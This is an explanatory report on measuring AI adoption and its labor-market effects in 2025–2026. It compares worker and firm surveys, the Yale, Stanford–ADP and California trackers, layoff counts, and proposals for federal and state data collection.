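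The survey results are closer for daily use when it is measured as a share of AI users. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) reports that 12 percent of all workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI daily in November 2025 and 40.7 percent used it at all, so about 29 percent of users were daily users. Gallup's latest figures, 15 percent and 52 percent, give the same share, and Hartley and colleagues found 33 percent. The surveys seem to differ mainly in their estimates of how many workers use AI occasionally.

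Pew's figure is the lowest of the individual surveys, although "ever used" is the easiest threshold to meet. It is also the oldest figure, covers only one product, and includes adults over 64. An "ever used" measure would barely show a decline in actual use, because someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 still counts years later.

### From a share of firms to a share of workers

The largest discrepancy is between the Census Bureau's 18 percent and the executive survey's 78 percent for the United States. Yotzov and colleagues describe the second figure as a share of firms, but Allen explains that it weights each firm by its number of employees. It therefore estimates the share of workers whose employer uses AI, whether or not those workers use it themselves.

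This weighting matters because most firms are small but most people work for large ones. The table uses Allen's figures for the size distribution of American firms, but the adoption rates are invented.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Invented adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 17% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 35% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 60% |

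Weighting the adoption rate for each firm size by its share of firms gives an overall rate of 18 percent of firms. Weighting by share of employment instead gives 44 percent of workers. The largest firms account for half a percentage point of the first total and 34 points of the second.

Allen thinks differences in firm size probably explain much of the discrepancy. They are unlikely to explain all of it. Unweighted, 69.4 percent of the American firms in the executive survey used AI, and 38.2 percent had fewer than 50 employees. If 18 percent of all firms use AI, the rate among these small firms can be at most about 19 percent. Even if every larger firm in the sample used AI, the total would be only 69 percent (0.382 × 19 + 61.8). Size could therefore fully explain the discrepancy only if practically every firm with 50 or more employees had adopted AI, which is hard to believe.

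### How wording changes the answer

The Census Bureau's figures on AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", so an accounting firm that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no. The Bureau then changed the question to cover any business function.

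Allen's growth figures imply that adoption under the old question was about 9.6 percent in September 2025, up from 5.7 percent a year earlier. Under the new question, it was about 18 percent by the end of December. Most of this increase must come from the change in wording, since adoption had grown by only about 4 points in the year to September. Manufacturers' reported adoption rose by 159 percent between the two versions, compared with 47 percent for professional services, perhaps because manufacturers were using AI mainly in their offices.

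Yotzov and colleagues give executives a checklist that includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing. A checklist can remind people of uses they would otherwise forget, and a warehouse with robots can count as an adopter even if nobody there uses a chatbot. When Allen counts only language models, the employment-weighted figure falls from 78 to 54 percent, much closer to the 41 percent of workers who reported using generative AI in the same month.

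Adoption estimates also depend on who answers the survey. In late 2025, about 38 percent of employees told Gallup that their organization had adopted AI to improve its practices, while executives' answers implied 78 percent. The employee figure rose three points to 41 percent in February 2026. Employees may not know about systems in other departments. Executives may also feel pressure to present their companies as modern, a possibility that Allen says needs more research.

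### The apparent fall in workplace use

In the June 2026 edition of its research note, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that some recent work showed AI use at work falling after earlier increases. By November, the Lab had specified on its page that the decline appeared in the survey by Hartley and colleagues, and that the other two surveys still showed workplace use rising.

A real nationwide decline should have appeared in all three surveys, but Bick and colleagues' figure rose from 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 43.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and Gallup's rose from 45 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 52 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The decline in Hartley and colleagues' survey is therefore more likely to reflect a change in who answered, or in how people understood the questions, than a widespread fall in AI use.

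Alternatively, workers may no longer think of AI as a separate tool now that it is part of ordinary office software, which could lower reported use while actual use grows. But this should affect every survey to some extent, so it does not explain well why only one showed a decline.

In Bick and colleagues' surveys, workplace AI use fell from 33.3 to 31.0 percent in late 2024, then rose for six quarters in a row. Each round includes about 3,500 employed people, so chance alone could produce a change of roughly 2 points. The dip also makes later growth look faster when measured from the fourth quarter of 2024. Use rose by 9.7 points between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, but by 4.1 points between the third quarters.

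### What firms use and expect to use

In the four countries covered by the first executive survey, 41 percent of firms used language models to generate text. About 30 percent used machine learning to process data, and a similar share used AI to create visual content. Smaller shares used image processing (20 percent), robotics (9 percent) and autonomous vehicles (3 percent).

American firms had the highest overall adoption, followed by those in the UK (71 percent), Germany (65 percent) and Australia (59 percent). The average of 69 percent weights each country by its number of responses. About a sixth of the responses came from the United States, so the average mostly reflects British and German firms.

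Executives also reported which kinds of AI they expected their firms to use over the next three years. In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab highlighted the wide gaps between current and expected use of robotics and autonomous vehicles. In the newer data from seven countries, data processing also has one of the largest gaps. The Canaries Dashboard uses the least exposed occupations, which are mostly manual, as its comparison group. If robots spread as executives expect, AI could also reduce employment in those occupations, and the gap between the groups would understate AI's total effect.

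Generative AI is the exception, since firms in most of the seven countries expect to use less of it. This is hard to take literally because more workers report using it each quarter. Executives may have chosen a different item on the list because they expect text generation to become part of other systems, though some firms may plan to drop tools that disappointed them.

The overall forecasts also look low. In the first survey, 75 percent of firms expected to use AI over the next three years, only 6 points more than already used it. In the newer survey, the expected net increase is 4 points. Yet adoption among British firms had risen from 61 to 71 percent in less than a year. Yotzov and colleagues show that executives are good at predicting their firms' sales and employment a year ahead, but this is weak evidence that they can predict their use of a new technology over three years.

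### Hours, tasks and missing workers

Carollo and colleagues find in a Federal Reserve staff paper that AI adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Census Bureau figures support the second finding, since about four in five businesses did not report using AI at the end of 2025.

Workers use generative AI for a small share of their working time. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), which draws on the Real-Time Population Survey, estimates that in May 2026 generative AI was used for 6.3 percent of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2 percent of them. In a 40-hour week, that averages about two and a half hours of use and 53 minutes saved per worker. If the 45 percent who use AI work typical hours, they use it for about 14 percent of their working time.

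The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About 28 percent did not use it at all, and 7 percent used it for more than five hours. American employees averaged about 1.8 hours, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

Use is also thinly spread across tasks. Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used generative AI, but there was no task for which more than 70 percent did. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that many firms limited AI to three tasks or fewer, and that workers sometimes used it when their firm had not adopted it.

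Bick and colleagues found that workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. If experience causes this difference, light users will come to use it more, even if the number of users stops growing.

A count of users also leaves out what they do with AI. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they spent less time searching and writing, while most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 percent of firms used AI to augment tasks. These answers describe AI complementing workers, whereas the payroll data link falling employment of young workers to automation.

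The task survey can be used to check the exposure scores behind the Canaries Dashboard against reported use. Bick and colleagues compared several such scores with actual adoption and found that they explained 5 to 53 percent of the variation across occupations. Clerical jobs in particular have high exposure but low use. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that only 16.8 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, compared with a predicted 61 percent, and only 7.6 percent of receptionists and information clerks do. The researchers also doubt measures based on chatbot logs, which rarely record the user's occupation.

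Worker surveys can miss automation that replaces people entirely, so low AI use among receptionists does not rule out that AI is reducing their employment. Suppose a call center has 100 agents, none of whom uses AI. It installs a chatbot that handles half the calls and over time reduces its staff to 50. A survey of the remaining agents would find no AI use, even though AI had halved the number of jobs. A survey of firms would count the call center as an adopter, but it would also count a company where one manager drafts emails with ChatGPT.

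## Other trackers of AI and jobs in 2025 and 2026

Adoption surveys measure how many people and firms use AI, but not how that use affects jobs. Several organizations regularly publish figures on AI and employment, and their conclusions often seem to contradict the Canaries Dashboard. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, finds no link between AI and total employment, and a California tracker shows no general rise in unemployment claims from workers in occupations exposed to AI.

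These results conflict less than they appear to, because the trackers measure different events. If a firm dismisses 50 programmers, many of them will file for unemployment benefits. If it instead hires 50 fewer graduates, employment of young programmers falls just as much, but probably few of the graduates it would have hired can file a claim.

### Yale's measure of the mix of occupations

The Budget Lab published its first results in October 2025 and has continued to publish updates under the title *Tracking the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*. It uses the monthly Current Population Survey (CPS). As the researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, they would expect fewer people to work in the occupations most at risk if AI were automating jobs at scale.

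Their main measure is the dissimilarity index, which, as Stan Ventures explains in a summary of the report, compares today's mix of jobs with an earlier one. The standard formula is:

dissimilarity index = ½ × sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment

Suppose clerks fall from 20 to 17 percent of all workers, nurses rise from 10 to 12 percent, cooks rise from 10 to 11 percent, and nothing else changes. The absolute changes add up to 6 percentage points, and the index is half of that, or 3. To restore the original mix, 3 percent of workers would have to change occupation.

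The researchers compared the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix of occupations changed only slightly faster after ChatGPT, and the faster change had begun before its release. They also found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure had hardly changed, and that the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs had not grown.

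The researchers acknowledge that computers and the internet took decades to transform work, so a similar start for AI doesn't rule out large effects later. Sampling error raises the index, because the formula counts every random rise or fall in an occupation's share as a change. Using the same survey for every period reduces this problem but may not remove it. Beech (2026) notes in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that the survey's response rate has declined over the past decade, so some of the slightly faster recent change could be noise.

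In its latest reading, from 14 October 2026, the Budget Lab similarly found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. The Budget Lab also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

In a follow-up study, *What We Do and Don't Know About How AI Is Affecting the Labor Market*, Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn (2026) addressed a weakness of simple comparisons between occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Suppose exposed occupations would normally grow by 2 percent a year and other occupations by 1 percent. If AI cut growth in the exposed occupations to 1 percent, both groups would grow equally fast, and a simple comparison would show no effect. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, they accounted for underlying differences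 between the two groups and still found no relationship between exposure and total employment. This makes it less likely that older trends are hiding a large overall effect.

### Why Yale finds no effect and Stanford finds a gap

The group of workers behind the Stanford result is too small to change the national mix of occupations much. Of every 100,000 workers in the payroll sample in November 2022, about 7,400 were early-career, and about 4,200 of those were in the two most exposed quintiles. By June 2026, this exposed group had about 890 fewer workers than it would have had if its employment had kept pace with that of less exposed young workers. Even if all 890 had gone into less exposed occupations, the dissimilarity index would have risen by only about 0.9 points.

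The actual effect on the index could be even smaller, because the index does not depend on workers' ages. If a company employs one fewer 23-year-old programmer and one more 40-year-old programmer, the mix of occupations stays the same. At ADP's clients, employment in the most exposed occupations similarly fell among young workers but grew among those aged 35 to 49.

Yale's other measure would also show little change if applied to the payroll data. In November 2022, 38.3 percent of the sample worked in the most exposed quintile. Employment in that quintile then grew by 1.1 percent a year. If employment in all the others had grown by 2.0 percent a year, as it did in the least exposed one, the most exposed quintile's share would have fallen by 0.7 points to 37.6 percent by April 2026, which could reasonably count as "remarkably steady".

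The Budget Lab would be much more likely to detect the decline if it spread to older workers. If employment in the two most exposed quintiles fell 11 percent at all ages and did not change elsewhere, their share of the sample would drop from 66 to about 63 percent. The researchers say their method might miss a small effect that is just starting but would clearly show a very large one. They consider their results consistent with evidence that AI may be hurting early-career workers.

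Yale's finding is therefore good evidence against widespread job losses, but it neither confirms nor refutes the Stanford gap, because the CPS includes too few young people in each occupation. Stanford's narrower focus also makes a false alarm more likely, since a small group can fall behind for many reasons.

### Unemployment claims in California

The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, looks for effects of AI among people who have lost their jobs. Since June 2026, it has published monthly counts of initial claims for unemployment insurance, sorted by the AI exposure of each claimant's previous occupation. Claimants choose that occupation from a list when they apply. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) introduced the tracker in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. They measure exposure in two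 ways, with the β score that the Canaries Dashboard also uses and with Anthropic's data on Claude use.

The researchers found no surge in claims from exposed occupations across the state through May 2026. On the β measure, highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8 percent in 2017–2019, and they report no statistically significant increase. In the newest figures, from California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), claims from highly exposed occupations averaged about 49,800 a month in the three months to October 2026, which was 1.3 percent below the previous reading and within the normal range of fluctuation.

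Claims did rise in some groups. Among people with a bachelor's degree, monthly claims from those in highly exposed jobs rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claimants with similar education but less exposed jobs had no comparable lasting increase. Claims also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the measure based on Claude data, and were elevated in the information and professional services industries.

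Hyman and colleagues conclude that lower headcounts reflect layoffs as well as reduced hiring. But in the payroll records, exposed young workers did not become more likely to leave their jobs relative to less exposed ones. Both findings can be right because they cover different people. A 40-year-old programmer who loses a job in San Francisco appears in the California figures for exposed graduates but doesn't affect Stanford's early-career index.

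AI's contribution to the increase is less clear. Claims from exposed graduates peaked in mid-2023, when few companies were using AI widely and technology firms were reversing their pandemic hiring. Claims are also usually high in the middle of the year. The increase that remained in 2025 and 2026 is harder to attribute to the pandemic, but a count of claims does not show how many people were working in each group. If the number of exposed graduates working in a state rises by 10 percent and their risk of losing a job stays the same, their claims will also rise by 10 percent.

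The researchers tested whether their method could detect layoffs attributed to AI. They examined claims at six large employers that had announced such layoffs, around the dates in their legal notices. Before the layoffs, workers at the six employers filed about 100 claims a week in total. Claims then rose sharply, especially among workers in highly exposed occupations, and about 58 percent of affected workers filed within ten weeks.

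This is good evidence that the data can reveal mass layoffs, but not that AI caused these layoffs, since the researchers relied on company statements and media reports to choose the employers. A single layoff of 1,000 people would also be hard to see in the statewide figures, because it would lead to about 580 claims over ten weeks, compared with about 50,000 claims a month statewide.

The tracker is least useful for young workers, the group at the center of the Stanford findings. Hyman and colleagues saw no disproportionate increase among young claimants, but they note that young people often haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits. The California Policy Lab leaves claimants aged 16 to 25 out of its age chart because there are so few that their figures are erratic, though it includes them in the downloadable data.

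### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

A simpler approach is to count the job cuts for which employers name AI as a reason. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas does this every month. It counted 142,393 such cuts from January to November 2026, or 21 percent of all announced cuts (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The total at the same point in 2025 was 54,694. According to a December 2026 report in *Fortune*, Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026.

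These numbers are small compared with the labor market. Goldman's total is about 0.13 percent of the country's roughly 160 million jobs. Challenger's figures for 2025 and 2026 add up to about 197,000, which suggests that employers made most of these announcements in those two years. The employment gap among young workers opened well before then, so anyone relying on layoff counts would have missed its early growth.

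Employers can exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, because adopting AI sounds better to investors than having hired too many people. In SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal note that industry leaders and labor economists are skeptical of many layoff announcements that cite AI. Some companies seem to be correcting their pandemic over-hiring. Others want to free up cash for AI investments, so AI is a reason for their layoffs even though it hasn't taken over the work of the people who lost their jobs.

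The counts can also miss some of AI's effects. A company whose chatbot takes over some customer calls can cut jobs without layoffs by not replacing agents who leave. Human resources executives say that AI's effects are more evident in combined roles and avoided hiring, according to SIEPR. A company that does dismiss people may blame the economy, either to avoid bad publicity or because it cannot separate the economy's effects from AI's.

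These errors don't cancel out predictably, so the counts are neither an upper nor a lower limit on the jobs lost to AI. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The Challenger figure more than doubled in a year, which could mean that AI replaced more workers or that it became a more acceptable explanation. AI-related cuts rose again in November after three quiet months, and the firm's chief revenue officer said that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI too. This last detail is more informative because over-hiring by technology companies alone would not explain those employers' cuts well.

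### What government agencies collect

No federal agency publishes a series that combines workers' ages, their occupations and their employers' use of AI. Beech, a former Labor Department official now at the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, concludes that existing federal data cannot yet show whether AI is changing the labor market.

The Census Bureau's data come closest to the Stanford–ADP indicators. The Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they use AI, and the linked records behind its Quarterly Workforce Indicators show workers' moves between jobs, with a delay of four to six months. But the Bureau has not linked the survey answers to the employment records. If it did, researchers could compare hiring by age nationwide at firms that use AI and firms that don't, instead of relying on data from ADP's customers.

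Even then, the linked records would not show workers' occupations. Employers usually report each worker's earnings to the state without a job title, although a growing number of states have started to collect titles and hours. If every state did so, the linked records would be close to the data that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call ideal for testing their results nationally, though they would arrive later than payroll data.

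The Census survey also provides a direct but crude measure of AI's effects on jobs. Only 5 percent of firms report any change in employment from AI, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses, according to SIEPR. Total employment may still have changed, because a firm that adds two workers counts as much as one that cuts 500. The answers are also reliable only if managers know how many people they would have hired without AI.

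The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks the unemployment rate of recent college graduates, which was 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier. The rate does not separate graduates by the AI exposure of the jobs they want, and it counts those who settle for unsuitable work as employed.

The federal government's AI Action Plan directed the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to evaluate AI's effects on the labor market, according to GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts*. The department intends to work with the statistical agencies on recurring studies of adoption, displaced jobs and wages. Beech still described the hub as a plan in August 2026.

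*Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes asking three questions about AI adoption in the CPS every month. It also proposes including questions about AI in a new long-term survey of young Americans that begins in 2027. The monthly questions would link AI use to age and occupation for the same people, but the samples would still be small. They would also reveal little about people who never got a job because an employer used AI instead. The youth survey could reveal more about them because it will follow the same people as they look for work, but its results will take years.

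### Proposals to make employers report

Some lawmakers want to collect data on AI-related layoffs directly from employers. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor when they lay people off because of AI, and the department would compile their answers into a public report (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025).

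Under the bill, employers would report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled mainly for that reason, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026). The number of unfilled vacancies could fill the largest gap in layoff counts, but it would also be the hardest figure to report accurately, because a company that plans its budget around AI from the start may never create a vacancy to report.

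The Clarity Act was one of six bills on AI's labor market effects that members of Congress introduced between mid-March 2025 and mid-March 2026. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, which some of the bills would require. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that two senators, one from each party, were still pressing for better data in July 2026. Two bipartisan bills with new data requirements, the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, were still proposals in August.

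New York's legislature went further in June 2026, when both houses passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to file annual reports on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill, the AI Labor Information Act, was still unsigned in August, when its sponsors and union leaders urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)). Giella reports that three states require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs.

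Mandatory reports would cover employers that make no public announcement, but they would not make the stated reasons more reliable. A company could still blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI to escape criticism. The reports would be more useful if employers had to give facts they can check, such as how many people they hired in each occupation and age group and which AI systems they use. Researchers could then compare employers without relying on each company's explanation.

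The Budget Lab's researchers want Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other AI companies to publish data on how individuals and businesses use their products, as Anthropic already does. This data would help show where automation is spreading, but not whether the businesses using these products have changed their hiring.

### Which changes each tracker can detect

The table compares the main trackers and government series.

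| Source | Delay or frequency | Coverage | Age and occupation detail | What would count as an AI effect | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries Dashboard | About three to six weeks | 25,000 long-standing ADP clients | Both | Exposed young workers fall behind less exposed workers of the same age | Firms that open or close |
| Yale tracker | A few weeks | About 60,000 households nationwide | Both, but the main results combine all ages | The mix of occupations changes unusually fast, or exposed jobs shrink | Changes in small groups |
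| California claims tracker | Two to four weeks | People who claim benefits in one state | Both, but the age chart omits ages 16–25 | Claims rise more in exposed occupations | People who were never hired or cannot claim |
| Challenger layoff count | Days | Announced job cuts | Neither | The employer names AI as a reason | Unannounced cuts and unfilled jobs |
| New York Fed graduate series | Quarterly | Recent graduates nationwide | Recent graduates only, not sorted by AI exposure | Graduates' unemployment rises relative to other groups' | Graduates in unsuitable jobs or no longer looking |
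| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Four to six months | Employers nationwide | Age only | Young people's hiring falls in exposed industries | Changes between occupations in an industry |
| Census business survey | Every two weeks | Businesses nationwide | Neither | Firms say AI changed their employment | The number of jobs affected |

The Canaries Dashboard is the best of these trackers for detecting a fall in entry-level hiring early. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators can show whether the fall extends beyond ADP's clients, but only by industry and several months later. Graduate unemployment may rise too, unless graduates who aren't hired take other jobs or return to school. The California tracker and the layoff counts could show no change, even if many employers stopped hiring entry-level workers.

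Mass layoffs would appear in these trackers in nearly the reverse order. Layoff counts can include an announcement within days, and the California tracker can show the resulting claims within weeks if there are enough of them. The Canaries Dashboard would show the fall in headcount only if the company survived and stayed with ADP. The Yale tracker would change noticeably only after a much larger shock than any so far. Even if all 208,000 people in Goldman's count had left exposed occupations for less exposed ones, the dissimilarity index would have risen by only about 0.13 points.

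Measures of AI use, such as the Adoption Monitor, the Anthropic Economic Index and Ramp's data on business spending, can't detect either change. Their figures could rise just as quickly whether companies used AI to replace beginners or to help existing staff.

Freelancers are largely missing from the employment data too. A magazine that replaces its freelance illustrators with an image generator does not have to announce a layoff. The illustrators are not on its payroll and usually cannot claim unemployment insurance. The CPS includes self-employed people, but an illustrator who loses half her clients still counts as employed in the same occupation.
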